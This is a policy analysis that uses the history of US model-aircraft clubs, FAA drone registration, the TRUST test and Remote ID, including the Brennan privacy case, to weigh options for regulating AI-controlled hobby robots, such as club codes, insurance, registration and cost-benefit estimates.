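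Those are small numbers for an association that had more than 180,000 members in 2015. If membership was about the same in 2008, there was one claim a year for every 4,000 members. But claims undercount accidents because home insurance pays first, and Preston thought the most likely injury was a cut from one's own propeller, which few people would report to the AMA. Neither source includes the number of flights members made, and there is no matching figure for people who flew without joining.

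Even a reliable low rate wouldn't show that the code was responsible. The injured were typically fellow members taking part in the hobby, and the AMA estimated that 70 to 80 percent of the money it paid out went to members or their families. We would expect this if remote fields kept strangers out of range, however well the members flew. Members were also unusual in that someone who has spent a winter building an airplane has a strong reason not to crash it, even without a code.

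Preston's column suggests that clubs found their own rules hard to enforce. One club's members wanted fines or expulsion for people who stood on the runway or flew behind the pits, where pilots prepare their models. The board replied that the club had enough rules but members weren't following them. Both of Preston's clubs had the same difficulty, and in one, respected "old-timer" members broke the rules more often than newcomers did. Cars were involved in more than half the claims, so he urged clubs to check whether they had 80 feet between the parking area and the flight line. Moving a parking lot farther away protects cars even when members ignore the rules. But the AMA had published the recommended distance, so the effects of the field's layout and of the rules can't be fully separated.

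A before-and-after comparison would be more informative. *General Aviation Accidents* made one for the US Air Force's flying clubs, which use full-size aircraft, and linked an improvement in their safety record after 1994 to tighter rules. It found no difference in accident rates between large and smaller clubs. The result is only weak support for volunteer clubs, because the Air Force clubs serve a military organization that can ground a pilot. A better test for model flying would follow the same members at club fields and in public parks, and count their flights in both places.

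The clubs were good at passing on lessons, including embarrassing ones. Two models controlled on the same radio frequency could interfere with each other, so clubs used a board and numbered pins to show which frequencies were taken. Preston suggested a change to this system in May 1982, and a Virginia club adopted a new system. A member there mistook another flyer's pin for his own, removed it and hurried to start his airplane. The airplane broke loose and hit the other flyer, who needed stitches in his hand. The club described the accident in its newsletter, and Preston repeated the account in the national magazine, admitting that his advice may have contributed. A robotics community could easily share its accidents in the same way.

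### Who flies at club sites

The clubs could only influence people they reached, and the best measure of their reach is the FAA's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Survey Report 2024*. The FAA drew its sample from two registries, one for recreational flyers and one for Part 107 registrants. It aimed for 30 people of each type in every county and took everyone eligible where there were fewer. From January 17 to March 31, 2025, it emailed 97,857 registrants, 54,634 of them recreational, across 2,263 counties and asked about their flying in 2024. The response rate was 24.3 percent overall and 26 percent among recreational registrants.

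Recreational flyers in the survey reported what share of their flights took place in an FAA-Recognized Identification Area (FRIA), a fixed site where aircraft may fly without Remote ID. Most FRIAs are club fields. Sixteen percent of respondents made at least 90 percent of their flights in a FRIA, 77 percent made less than 10 percent of their flights in one, and only about 7 percent fell in between.

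The FAA then divided respondents at the halfway mark. It also compared those who called themselves model aircraft flyers with those who called themselves drone flyers:

| Average for 2024 | Mostly inside FRIAs | Mostly outside FRIAs | Model aircraft flyers | Drone flyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 103.7 | 37.9 | 132.3 | 30.1 |
| Aircraft owned | 10 | 2.5 | 13.8 | 1.6 |
| Aircraft flown | 5.9 | 1.7 | 7.8 | 1.4 |
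| Quadcopters flown | 0.83 | 1.46 | 0.17 | 1.46 |
| Aircraft of 5 to 15 pounds flown | 2.30 | 0.15 | 3.13 | 0.04 |

People who flew mostly in FRIAs made 2.7 times as many flights and owned four times as many aircraft, many of them heavier. Some of the more detailed figures need caution. The average number of fixed-wing aircraft flown inside FRIAs was 7.47, higher than the 5.9 given for all aircraft, perhaps because many questions were optional and different people answered each one. Averages also overstate how much most people fly. The FAA's *Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Survey Report 2023* gives recreational registrants an average of 54.9 flights a year but a median of only 10.

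Club flyers fly so often that they account for a disproportionate share of flights. Between 16 and 23 percent of respondents must have flown mostly in FRIAs. At the averages in the table, these respondents made between 34 and 45 percent of all reported flights. A regulator that worked only through clubs would therefore reach a good deal of the flying but fewer than a quarter of the flyers.

Club members' true share of flyers is probably lower still, because the survey reached only registered owners. It missed people who ignored the registration rule and hobbyists whose drones are light enough to be exempt. Club members are more likely to have registered, since the AMA's handbook tells them to, and they may also be more willing to answer a long email about their hobby. The split also leaves out the 2,982 Part 107 registrants, 36 percent of those who responded, who had flown only for fun.

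The survey sampled up to 30 people per county, which gives a rural county as much weight as Los Angeles. The FAA adjusted for this when it estimated that recreational flyers made 21.7 million flights in 2024, but the 16 and 77 percent figures appear to be unadjusted shares of respondents. Respondents also reported a year of flights from memory. The published results don't cover accidents, so they can't show whether flying at a club is safer.

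Preliminary results for 2025 look better for the clubs, but they are not evidence that clubs are growing, because the FAA changed the survey. The agency reported that 26 percent of recreational respondents who flew that year made at least half their flights at flying sites, a category that now included fixed sites with altitude privileges as well as FRIAs. It also sampled people with more than two registered aircraft separately. They made up 34 percent of recreational respondents, while only about 8 percent of recreational flyers in the registry had registered three or more aircraft or Remote ID modules.

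### What federal recognition gives a club

The 2018 law requires recreational flyers to follow the safety guidelines of a hobby organization recognized by the FAA. To qualify as a community-based organization, a group must be a tax-exempt nonprofit whose mission is to further model aviation, have comprehensive safety guidelines, and support education and local flying sites. The FAA took four years to publish a procedure for recognition, and the AMA said it would be first in line, according to AOPA's *Model aircraft leaders welcome potential FAA recognition* (2022). The FAA has since recognized several others, including one for people who fly with video goggles.

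Recognition gives an organization and its members privileges that other hobbyists don't have. A recognized organization can apply for a FRIA, where members can keep flying old and home-built aircraft that have no Remote ID equipment. There were 2,481 FRIAs at the end of 2024 and 2,655 a year later. The AMA can also grant temporary fixed-site status to a sanctioned event away from a club's usual field. The event needs that status for flights above 400 feet or models over 55 pounds.

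Unlike the exemption in section 336, this arrangement ties each privilege to a place or an aircraft that someone can inspect. The privileges also encourage clubs to look after their sites, since everyone could lose the field if one member is reckless.

The law does much less for hobbyists outside the clubs, because Congress could extend the clubs' written rules to them but not the social pressure that went with those rules. These hobbyists must follow a recognized organization's guidelines, but they don't have to join one. A beginner can comply by reading the AMA's code online and flying alone in a park, with no instructor, no club insurance, and nobody nearby to object if they fly over a playground.

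### The clubs' complaint and the FAA's answer

Club members believed they were being penalized for other people's behavior. Hanson told Congress that the AMA had reviewed more than 700 FAA sighting reports and found that only about 3.5 percent were explicitly marked as a near miss or near mid-air collision. Some reports involved military or commercial drones, and he argued that nobody should assume an unidentified operator was a hobbyist. He wanted the FAA to punish reckless flyers under existing law and educate newcomers. The AMA had already helped start a campaign, Know Before You Fly, and six manufacturers and distributors had agreed to include its leaflets with their products.

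Part of this case was strong, since the FAA itself later described model aircraft operators and drone operators as "functionally different", and its survey supports that. But no one could tell from the sighting reports whether club members were responsible, because the pilots were rarely identified. Leaflets were also a weak substitute for an instructor standing beside a beginner.

The FAA considered the hobby exemption a barrier to identifying all drones. From the ground, a careful club member's aircraft looks much like anyone else's. The agency's 2019 Remote ID proposal made a narrow concession to the clubs, giving them 12 months to apply for exempt sites, after which the FAA would have accepted no new ones. The final rule dropped the deadline and let schools apply as well. Traditional modelers could carry on mostly as before at their own fields, but had to add equipment to fly older models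 anywhere else.

That was a reasonable settlement, though it came late. The clubs had a good argument for different treatment at places they controlled, but a much weaker one for an exemption that applied wherever members flew, especially when the FAA could not tell who was a member.

### Rules in hobby robotics communities

Robotics hobbyists have no equivalent of the AMA. They gather in several kinds of communities, and the rules those communities publish cover different things.

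Many builders of small robot arms learn the hobby through open-source projects such as LeRobot. Their assembly guides explain how to set up the motors, and volunteers answer questions in chat groups and on code-sharing sites. These projects usually publish codes of conduct that cover harassment and insults between contributors, but not how close a child may sit to a moving arm. A project also can't easily add a binding safety code to its software license, because the usual definition of open source forbids restrictions on who may use the software or for what purpose. A moderator can ban someone from the chat group, but that person keeps the software and the robot.

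Makerspaces, shared workshops with tools such as 3D printers and saws, are much closer to a flying club. Many require training before a member may use a dangerous machine, and can suspend someone who ignores the rules. They commonly forbid members to leave a laser cutter running unattended because it can start a fire. The same rule should apply to a robot arm working near heat, but a makerspace's rules usually cover its own tools, not robots that members bring in and control with a laptop.

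Robot combat, in which builders drive armed machines against each other inside a closed arena, has the most relevant technical rules. SPARC, a volunteer group whose rules many American events use, requires robots to stop moving if they lose the radio signal and to carry a physical lock on their weapons outside the arena. If a robot can move, seek a target or fire a weapon without human control, a light must show when it is in autonomous mode, and its operator must be able to turn the autonomous functions off remotely. Those functions must also shut down if the signal fails. Builders wrote these rules for simple sensors and programs, but the rules would work just as well if a language model were choosing the movements.

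Student competitions have the strongest supervision. In the FIRST Robotics Competition, high school teams build robots that can weigh more than 100 pounds and run by themselves for a short period at the start of each match. Inspectors check each robot before it competes. Students can stop their robot with an emergency button, and a light on the robot flashes whenever the robot can move. Adult mentors work with the teams throughout the season.

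| Community | Shared site | Insurance | Training | Power to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects and forums | Only at occasional events | None for builders | Written guides and volunteers' answers | Can close an account |
| Makerspaces | Workshop | Usually for the premises | Often required for dangerous tools | Can end a membership |
| Robot combat | Arena | Usually through the organizer or venue | Informal help from other builders | Can reject a robot or ban a competitor |
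| Student competitions | Competition field and team workshop | Usually through the organizer or school | Adult mentors | Can disqualify a robot or team |

These communities don't usually insure a member's robot at home. The AMA's policy shows why that gap would be hard to fill. It excludes injuries to the member's own household. That matters little at a flying field, but it would leave most of the people near a robot arm in a kitchen uncovered.

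### Which builders the communities reach

Open-source projects reach the most builders but have the least power over them. In 2026, people who assemble an SO-101 robot arm will almost certainly read its guide and install its software, and many also ask strangers for help when a motor doesn't respond. A safety page in the assembly guide, just before the step where the arm first moves, would reach people who would never look for a robot club. It could include instructions to clamp the base, keep a power switch within reach and make the first run slowly with an empty gripper.

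The chance to give clubs a part in the rules may not last long. Camera drones weakened the clubs' influence because people could fly them without help, and the Microduck or Unitree's R1 could do the same in robotics. Someone who can unbox a walking robot and talk to it may never visit a forum. The rules would then have to reach buyers through the companies that sell these products and the apps that run them, and experience with drones suggests that a leaflet in the box is not enough.

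Makerspaces and competitions reach fewer people, but their organizers can watch those people work. They suit builders of heavier machines, who need space and tools, and students, who already have a mentor. They miss people who build a kit alone at home and people who hide a project because other members would object. No voluntary community can do much about someone who wants to hurt people.

A regulator should find out how large these groups are before giving any of them a legal role. The FAA asked about FRIAs only in 2024, six years after Congress wrote clubs into the current law. A regulator could use a short survey to ask robot buyers whether they belong to a workshop, where they get help and how many hours their robot runs. It should recruit people through sellers as well as forums, because a survey posted only in forums would mostly reach forum users.

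### What recognition could offer in return for a code

The FAA could reward clubs with exemptions because its rules already restricted drone hobbyists. Robot hobbyists face few restrictions on use today, so official recognition would bring them little benefit until a general rule exists. If a regulator adopted force limits for complete robots and a supervision rule for dangerous tasks, as the previous section suggested, it could let a recognized workshop test stronger robots behind a barrier. In the EU, where someone who builds a robot for personal use can count as its manufacturer, lawmakers could accept a club inspection in place of the technical documents required of manufacturers.

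A statute could also help careful owners in court by treating compliance with a recognized code as evidence of reasonable care, though not as a complete defense. The hobbyist whose robot arm spilled coffee on a friend would then have a standard to follow, and the friend could point to any step the hobbyist had skipped.

Group insurance would probably attract more people than either of these. The AMA and its insurer paid out about $5.2 million between 1999 and early 2008. At the 2015 membership, that is between three and four dollars per member a year, before administrative costs and more than $1 million set aside for pending cases. Robots may cost more or less to insure, and nobody has the claims data to tell. An insurer could start with small fixed arms and charge more for machines that walk, much as the AMA offered a cheaper membership for light models. Cover for guests would be useful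 even if household members remained excluded.

In return, a recognized group should have a code that goes beyond good intentions. Much of it could come from rules that already exist:

- The person in charge can override the AI model at all times, as AMA pilots must be able to override an autopilot.
- A light shows when the robot is under AI control, and the robot stops safely if it loses its connection.
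- A line on the floor or table marks how far the robot can reach, and guests stay behind it.
- Someone experienced checks a heavy or walking robot before its first run near other people.
- Members report accidents and near misses, including those that cost nothing.

A humanoid might have to sit down before it can stop safely. The override rule is hard to meet because a person watching a fast arm may not react in time. A drone pilot who takes over from an autopilot often has some empty air around the drone, but a robot's gripper may be a few centimeters from a hand.

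The group should also have to publish its accident and claims figures every year, along with an estimate of the hours its members' robots ran. The AMA asked Congress to trust its safety record without providing an accident rate, which weakened a good case. Anyone should be able to read the code for free and follow it without joining the group. The regulator should also be willing to recognize more than one group, because a single group run by experienced builders might write rules that mainly suit people like them.

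Any exemption should apply to a workshop, an event or an inspected robot. It should not extend to members' homes, where nobody else from the club is present to notice if a guest steps over the safety line.

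## Registering owners and testing their knowledge

Hobby clubs reach only a minority of drone owners, so the FAA set up a registry, and later a free safety test, to reach the rest. The registry has worked fairly well as a mailing list but poorly for finding out who flew a particular drone. No one knows yet how many hobbyists ignore it.

### What a hobbyist has to do

A hobbyist who owns a drone weighing more than 250 grams registers on the FAA's DroneZone website. FAA's *How to Register Your Drone* lists what to have ready: a physical address, an email address, a phone number, the drone's make and model, its Remote ID serial number if it has one, and a payment card. Registration costs $5, lasts three years and covers every drone the hobbyist owns, while a $5 registration under Part 107 covers only one drone. A hobby registration isn't valid for Part 107 flights, so a hobbyist who takes a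 paid job has to register the drone used for it again.

The task force that proposed the 250-gram limit also designed much of this procedure. Tobe (2015), in *Drone registration Task Force makes 11 key recommendations*, reports that the group wanted people to register themselves rather than each drone, with a minimum age of 13 and no fee. The FAA accepted the first two ideas but charged a fee, because federal law requires it to recover the cost of registering aircraft. It chose $5, the price of registering an airplane since 1966.

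The group also recommended requiring people to register when they fly a drone rather than when they buy it. The FAA had considered registration at the point of sale, but manufacturers and retailers thought it too onerous. This left registration to buyers, many of whom had never dealt with the FAA.

After registering, the owner marks every drone with the registration number. The FAA's *How to Label Your Drone* allows an engraving, a permanent label or permanent marker, as long as the number is visible from outside. Owners could put the number inside the battery compartment until 2019, when the FAA changed the rule so that police would not have to handle a drone that might contain explosives.

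Recreational flyers must also take the Recreational UAS Safety Test, or TRUST, even if their drones are too light to register. FAA's *TRUST for Industry* explains that the agency writes the material and approved outside organizations offer it online for free. The test usually takes 30 minutes or less, according to Know Before You Fly's *The Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST)*. Flyers correct their wrong answers until they reach 100 percent, so nobody who finishes can fail. The certificate never expires, but under FAA guidance, anyone who loses it must take the test again.

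TRUST is therefore closer to a short lesson than an exam. A beginner can learn the 400-foot limit from it, but it screens nobody out, and someone who took it in 2021 never has to learn about later rule changes.

### The 2020 review

In 2018 Congress ordered an outside assessment of the registry. The National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), a nonprofit that advises government agencies, interviewed more than 40 people and compared the registry with others in the United States and abroad. The FAA included NAPA's full review, *Fulfilling the Promise of Small Unmanned Aircraft Registration* (2020), in its 2021 report to Congress, *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft*.

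NAPA estimated that owners had failed to register as many as 200,000 drones. It started from the FAA's belief that there were 40 percent more recreational drones than registrations, then divided up the difference:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Recreational registrations in February 2020 | 1,100,000 |
| Additional drones (40 percent of registrations) | 440,000 |
| Of these, extra drones belonging to registered owners (half) | 220,000 |
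| Of these, drones whose owners had not registered (25 to 50 percent) | 110,000 to 220,000 |

The inputs to this calculation are weak. The 40 percent came from market reports and an AMA survey of its own members, who own far more aircraft than most people. The FAA also supplied the percentages used to divide the difference, and the review gives no evidence for them. At the low end, a quarter of the additional drones are unexplained. The review also treats the result as a number of drones in one chapter and a number of people in another.

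The starting figure of 1.1 million must have included many people who had already given up the hobby, because the first large batch of registrations did not expire until December 2020, according to FAA forecasters. For drones flown under Part 107, the FAA assumed that every owner had registered. NAPA doubted this because the FAA had estimated commercial sales in 2016 alone at more than 600,000, but only about 400,000 commercial drones were on the registry four years later.

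The more important finding was that no FAA office had the job of tracking non-compliance. The FAA told Congress that it followed registrations closely and that "each sUAS registration is an act of compliance". That is true, but a count of registrations doesn't measure how many owners failed to register.

The FAA accepted nine of NAPA's 19 recommendations, accepted three in part and refused seven. Three of the refused proposals would have reorganized the agency, mainly by giving its drone integration office authority over the registry and its budget. The FAA said this would be costly without measurably improving safety. The FAA seems to have refused a fourth proposal by mistake. NAPA's second recommendation was to keep explaining the FAA's long-term plans for drones, but the FAA's response to it quoted and rejected a different passage, about expanding the integration office's authority.

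The other three refusals matter more to anyone designing a registry:

- NAPA wanted the FAA to consider requiring a software lock, so that a new drone would not fly until its owner indicated that they had registered and taken the test. The FAA replied that this would need a new regulation and that manufacturers could add locks voluntarily.
- NAPA wanted a broader set of performance figures, including how many warnings the FAA sent to owners and where. The FAA said its leaders already received such figures.
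- NAPA wanted an independent test of whether the enforcement system could handle more cases. The FAA preferred to monitor the system itself.

The FAA agreed in part to publish compliance trends, but only once Remote ID was working. Its 2026 forecast, published more than two years after Remote ID enforcement began, has detailed registration figures but no compliance rate.

### Why registrations don't give a compliance rate

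By the end of 2025, hobbyists had made more than 1.66 million registrations since the system opened, according to the latest FAA forecast. That total includes everyone who has quit, and only about 323,000 hobbyists had a current registration. In an average month of 2025, 4,782 new owners registered and 7,689 registrations expired or were canceled.

A compliance rate is the number of people who follow a rule divided by the number it applies to. The 323,000 is a reasonable estimate of the first number, though it includes some people who stopped flying within the last three years. The second number is unknown, and the result depends almost entirely on it:

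| Hobbyists who have to register | Compliance rate with 323,000 registered |
|---|---|
| 350,000 | 92 percent |
| 650,000 | 50 percent |
| 1,300,000 | 25 percent |

The FAA's estimates of how many drones are in use can't be used to work out how many owners never registered. The agency multiplies the number of registrants by the number of drones each is thought to have, so the estimates leave out anyone who isn't in the registry.

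The latest estimate also appears to contain an error. The FAA reports an average of 2.8 drones for 296,277 registrants and 5.0 for the other 26,802, which comes to about 964,000 drones, but the forecast gives 1.59 million.

A registry can grow while compliance falls. Suppose 1,000 people in a town have to register and 500 do, a rate of 50 percent. Over the next few years, 300 registered and 200 unregistered flyers quit, while 400 people take up the hobby and 100 of them register. The town has now recorded 600 registrations, up from 500, but only 300 of its 900 flyers are registered, or 33 percent.

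TRUST totals have the same weakness. The number of certificates rose by more than 290,000 in 2025, from 957,890 to more than 1.25 million, but only about 57,000 hobbyists registered for the first time that year. Many of the new certificate holders may fly drones under 250 grams, some may have retaken the test after losing a certificate, and others may own heavier drones that they never registered. The totals don't show how many people are in each group.

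### Reaching owners and tracing drones

The FAA wanted the registry to do two jobs: send safety information to owners, and connect a drone to the person responsible for it.

It did the first job reasonably well. The FAA emailed registrants to keep them away from the California wildfires of 2016 and 2018, Hurricane Matthew, the Super Bowl and the Iditarod sled race in Alaska. NAPA considered this a success and noted FAA research showing that registered hobbyists got most of their information by email. But the review gives no evidence that the emails stopped anyone from flying. The emails also don't reach people who haven't registered, including those who don't have to. The drone that hit a firefighting aircraft near Los Angeles in 2025 came from a product line light enough to be exempt.

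The registry was much worse at tracing drones. In 2018 the FAA recorded 2,428 events involving drones and obtained information about the operator in 77 of them, or about 3 percent. Most were unconfirmed, so some may have had no operator to find. But a registration number helps only if the owner has registered and marked the drone and somebody can get close enough to read it.

Even with a registration number, local police could not look up the owner themselves. They had to call one of the 13 FAA agents who covered the whole country and also worked on drug smuggling and other cases. The FAA planned to give police online access from October 2021.

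NAPA compared drone registration with the federal truck registry, which officials check when a truck pulls into a weigh station. Drones have no equivalent check, so NAPA called registration necessary but not sufficient and urged the FAA to hurry with Remote ID.

### The case against registration

Calandrillo, Oh and Webb (2020), in *Deadly Drones?*, argued that the FAA should abolish hobby registration. Calandrillo is a law professor. When the article appeared, Oh was a law student and Webb a professional drone pilot. They made five complaints:

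- Nobody can read a small handwritten number on a flying drone, and a serious crash may destroy it.
- The registry exposes the names and home addresses of hobbyists as young as 13.
- Terrorists and reckless flyers won't register.
- The FAA relies on busy local police to catch people who don't comply.
- Unofficial websites charge up to $150 for the $5 registration, and some imitate the FAA's design.

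The first, third and fourth complaints are largely right about tracing, and the figures for 2018 support them. But they hardly affect the registry's value as a mailing list. A careless beginner who registers because of a notice on the box is the person most likely to benefit from a wildfire warning, and the warning is just as useful to that beginner even if terrorists refuse to register.

The privacy complaint is serious but overstated. A heading in the article calls email addresses and phone numbers "freely accessible to the public", but a footnote quotes an FAA statement that it would not publish email addresses. The FAA's later filing, *Additional Elements for Unmanned Aircraft Registration*, says the agency removes personal details before releasing records, but gives registrants no assurance of confidentiality. In April 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that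 DroneZone lacked sufficient security controls. A registry that includes children should protect their details by law, so that a later administrator can't decide to release them.

The fake websites show how confusing registration was for beginners. The FAA warned people to use DroneZone but said it did not regulate the other sites. Fewer people would have used those sites if the drone's first screen had linked to DroneZone.

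### Registration in Britain and China

Britain distinguishes the person responsible for a drone from the person flying it. The responsible person needs an operator ID, which goes on the drone, and the person flying needs a flyer ID, which they get by passing a free online test. A parent can hold the operator ID for a drone that a 14-year-old flies with a flyer ID. Most hobbyists need both IDs and get them from the same website.

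Britain's separate IDs for operators and flyers make it clearer who has which duty. The operator must be an adult and pay a yearly fee, which was £9 when the system began in 2019. Because operators renew every year, people who quit drop off the register sooner than they do under the FAA's three-year period. The flyer ID lasts five years, so flyers have to retake the test and learn any new rules. But the operator ID on a drone is no easier to read from the ground than an American registration number, and Britain also relies on people to register themselves.

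China now requires drones to have a built-in registration check. Since June 2017, owners of drones weighing 250 grams or more have had to register under their real names and attach a code to the aircraft. A national regulation extended real-name registration to lighter civil drones in 2024. Under a mandatory standard that took effect on May 1, 2026, a new drone must stay grounded until its owner has registered it and the manufacturer's system has activated it. This is a stricter version of the software lock the FAA declined to require, because the owner can't get past it just by ticking a box.

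Activation prevents owners from flying unregistered because they forgot or didn't know the rule, since the drone won't take off until they register. It should also produce a much better count, because a regulator can compare activations with sales. But it works only on drones whose makers build it in, and a capable hobbyist can assemble a drone without it from parts and open flight software. It also gives the authorities a list linking every compliant owner's identity to a particular machine. And a high registration rate would not prove that people fly more safely, since reckless pilots can easily activate their drones too.

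### Three places to register a robot

A rule for AI-controlled hobby hardware could register the owner, the device or the account with the company that provides the AI model.

Registering the owner, as the FAA does, is the only method that can cover a home-built robot, but it depends on the builder knowing about the rule and deciding to comply. For drones, a clear event triggered the duty to register: the first outdoor flight. A robot arm is put together gradually over several evenings, so its builder may not notice when the duty begins.

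Registering the device at activation would work for a finished robot such as Unitree's R1, because the manufacturer controls its software. It would miss most of the cheaper hardware, since servos are generic parts and owners can print the frame themselves. An owner could also replace a registered robot's control board.

Activation also means that a robot could stop working if the manufacturer closes its servers. A rule should require companies to release the lock when they end support.

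Most model providers already ask customers for an email address and a payment card, and since 2025 OpenAI has required some developers to show government identification before using its most advanced models. A provider could also ask whether an account controls a physical device, but it would have trouble checking the answer, because a request to close a gripper looks the same whether the gripper is real or simulated. If an owner uses a robot through another developer's app, the provider may know only that developer.

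An owner needs no account to run an open-weight model on their own computer, or to run a robot on a program that a hosted model has already written. Strict identity checks could also push hobbyists toward open-weight models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as not wanting to link their passport to pictures of their living room.

| Where registration happens | Whom it covers best | Whom it misses |
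|---|---|---|
| Owner | People who know the rule and want to follow it | Buyers who never hear of it; anyone hiding a robot |
| Device, at sale or activation | Buyers of finished robots | Builders using generic parts; owners who replace the controller |
| Account with the model provider | People whose robots use a hosted model directly | Users of open-weight models, saved programs or other people's apps |

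Someone who buys loose servos, prints a frame and downloads a model would avoid the second and third methods without trying to. The first would formally apply, but only the builder would know that the robot existed. Even all three methods together would therefore miss home-built robots, whose behavior hobbyists have the most freedom to change.

Tracing the owner also adds little for a robot arm on a desk, because a guest it injures already knows who owns it. It would be more useful for a humanoid or rover that can knock over a stranger in the street and leave before anyone finds its owner.

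### What registration would cost for a $360 kit

The FAA's figures allow a rough estimate of what registration and a test would cost the owner of a $360 robot arm kit. The agency assumes that registering takes seven minutes and values an owner's time at $25.40 an hour, so registration costs $2.96 in time. A 30-minute test adds $12.70. With a $5 fee, the total is $20.66, or nearly 6 percent of the kit's price. That would be annoying but would hardly stop anyone from buying a kit.

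The system itself is the bigger expense when there are few owners. The FAA spends about $1.45 million a year running its registration website, three times as much as in 2015. That would be $72.50 a year for each owner if there were 20,000 robot owners, roughly the number of customers for one best-selling model.

To judge whether this is worthwhile, suppose that a serious injury costs $50,000 in treatment, lost work and suffering, and that the true risk is 3 serious injuries per 20,000 robots a year, the upper limit calculated earlier. The table covers three years and leaves out the fee, because the fee only moves part of the running cost to the owners.

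| Over three years | 20,000 owners | 1 million owners |
|---|---|---|
| Owners' time for registration and test | $0.3 million | $15.7 million |
| Running the system | $4.35 million | $4.35 million |
| Injuries it must prevent to break even | 93 | 400 |
| Injuries expected without it | 9 | 450 |

With 20,000 owners, the system could not pay for itself even if it prevented every injury and its running cost fell by two-thirds. With a million owners, it would have to prevent almost nine injuries in ten, and it is implausible that a form and a half-hour lesson would do that. Registration without the test would still need to prevent about 146 injuries, a third of the total. The $50,000 figure is an assumption, and fires or a more dangerous product could change the result. But a regulator would need good evidence of harm before requiring registration for a small arm.

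Sellers could do the useful part of registration, contacting owners, more cheaply and without a government database of people who own robot arms. They already have most buyers' email addresses, and a rule could require them to use those addresses for recalls and safety warnings and forbid other uses without the buyer's permission. Open-source projects could offer a similar mailing list to people who build from loose parts.

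For finished robots that can walk or drive out of the house, it makes more sense to register the owner at activation. The manufacturer could hold the owner's contact details and release them only after an injury, serious damage or a court order. The British distinction is useful here because one adult should be responsible for the robot, but guests shouldn't need an ID to ask it for a drink. A yearly message asking whether the owner still has the robot would keep the list current.

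The regulator should also measure compliance from the start, using a sample that doesn't come from its own registry. It could pick 1,000 buyers at random from sales records. If 800 of them still used their robots and 480 of those had registered, the compliance rate would be 60 percent, give or take about three points. This estimate would leave out home-built robots and people who refused to answer, but it would give the regulator a measured compliance rate, which the FAA still lacks after ten years of registering drones.

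A robot could also give a better test than TRUST. During setup, it could move slowly with an empty gripper and wait for the owner to press the stop button, then repeat the exercise at an unexpected moment. The software would record whether the robot stopped in time, and the owner would not have to give anyone their name. Setup software for kits could include the same exercise. It would take a minute or two and, unlike a multiple-choice question, would check whether the person in the room knows where the button is.

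## Making devices identify themselves in use

Someone watching a drone from the ground can't read the registration number on its shell. The FAA designed Remote ID to solve that problem and called it a "digital license plate" in the final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). Unlike a license plate, Remote ID also gives the pilot's location.

### From the drone to a name

A drone with built-in Remote ID starts broadcasting at take-off and continues until it shuts down. At least once a second, it sends:

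- its serial number
- its latitude, longitude, altitude and speed
- the latitude, longitude and altitude of the controller
- the time
- an emergency status, for example if the battery is low

Both horizontal positions must be accurate to within 100 feet, and the message can be no more than a second old, according to ASSURE's A50 report. The drone sends the message over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, on frequencies that need no license, so anyone nearby with a suitable phone and an app can read it. Neither the drone nor the phone needs an internet connection.

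Suppose a drone is hovering over an outdoor concert. A police officer within range opens the app and sees the drone's serial number and the location of its controller, in a parking lot 300 yards away. The officer can walk over and talk to the pilot without knowing the pilot's name. If the pilot leaves first, someone has to look up the serial number in the registration records, which only the FAA and people it authorizes can do.

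Hobbyists can comply in three ways. They can buy a drone with built-in Remote ID, which won't take off unless it is broadcasting, attach a broadcast module to an older or home-built aircraft, or fly without either at a FRIA, usually a club field. A module broadcasts the take-off point instead of the pilot's current position. Owners can move it between aircraft, so its serial number can be traced to the owner but not to a particular aircraft.

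The FAA tied Remote ID to registration, so the 250-gram exemption for hobbyists covers both.

### Why the FAA dropped the internet version

The FAA's 2019 proposal would also have required drones to send the message over the internet to private companies, which would have kept it for six months. The authorities could then have tracked drones wherever there was mobile coverage, without placing a receiver nearby.

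The FAA received about 53,000 comments on the proposal. Many pointed out that rural areas often lack coverage, although they are among the safest places to fly. Others warned that an attack on the companies' servers could ground drones across the country. The American Civil Liberties Union thought the benefit too small to justify the cost and the loss of privacy. The companies would have had to provide the service to the government for free and make their money from other products. When the FAA brought possible suppliers together in early 2020, they raised technical problems that the agency admitted it had not foreseen.

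In the final rule the FAA kept only the local broadcast and added the module option. These changes helped cut the estimated net cost over ten years from $582 million to $227 million. But a flight leaves no record if no receiver is close enough to pick up its broadcast.

The FAA announced its six-month delay in enforcement only four days before the September 2023 deadline. It had not finished processing applications for FRIAs, and broadcast modules were in short supply. Owners of older aircraft could comply only by adding a module or flying at a FRIA, and many of them would therefore have had no legal way to fly.

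### The privacy challenge

Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who owns the drone shop RaceDayQuads, asked the D.C. Circuit to strike down the rule. He argued that tracking pilots without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The court rejected his challenge in *Brennan v. Dickson* (2022), usually called *RaceDayQuads v. FAA*. Judge Pillard wrote for the court that people have little reason to expect privacy when they fly a drone in the open air, and contrasted drones with homes, cars and phones, where people live or keep private things.

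Brennan relied on cases in which the police had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days or obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone locations. Pillard answered that Remote ID reveals far less. Recreational pilots averaged seven flights a month, about 94 minutes in total, and by Brennan's own estimate the signal reached only about a mile. The FAA had no plans to collect or store the broadcasts. The serial number did not include anyone's name, and the FAA could release the owner's details only when its own enforcement work required that.

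Because Brennan challenged the whole rule, he had to show that the FAA could never apply it lawfully, and examples of possible abuse were not enough. Pillard left room for later challenges by pilots who could show that a particular use of Remote ID had invaded their privacy.

Such a pilot would have better evidence today. The FAA may not be building a history of flights, but others can. Under an FAA contract, ANRA Technologies (2023) collected local broadcasts, converted them into internet messages and shared them over a network. The A50 researchers stored almost 4.9 million position readings. SkySafe, which sells drone detection, searched 30 days of broadcasts from its own national sensor network for *Drone Manufacturers Fail FAA Remote ID Requirements* (2024).

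The FAA has also relaxed its limits on releasing names. Since September 8, 2023, it has been able to give owners' details to police investigating a possible violation of any law they enforce, according to GAO's *Drones* (2024). The FAA announced the change publicly, as Pillard had said it would have to.

Another weakness is that the serial number is fixed, so someone who sees a drone with the same number take off from the same backyard every weekend can work out whose it is without the registry. The FAA planned to let drones broadcast a temporary number instead, but that option was still unavailable when GAO reported in June 2024.

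### How many registrations list the equipment

The most detailed adoption figures come from the FAA's registries in April 2025, as reported by ASSURE:

| | Part 107 | Recreational |
|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 415,095 | 456,169 |
| Registrations with Remote ID equipment | 207,665 (50.0 percent) | 139,166 (30.5 percent) |
| Of these, built in | 81.3 percent | 76.2 percent |
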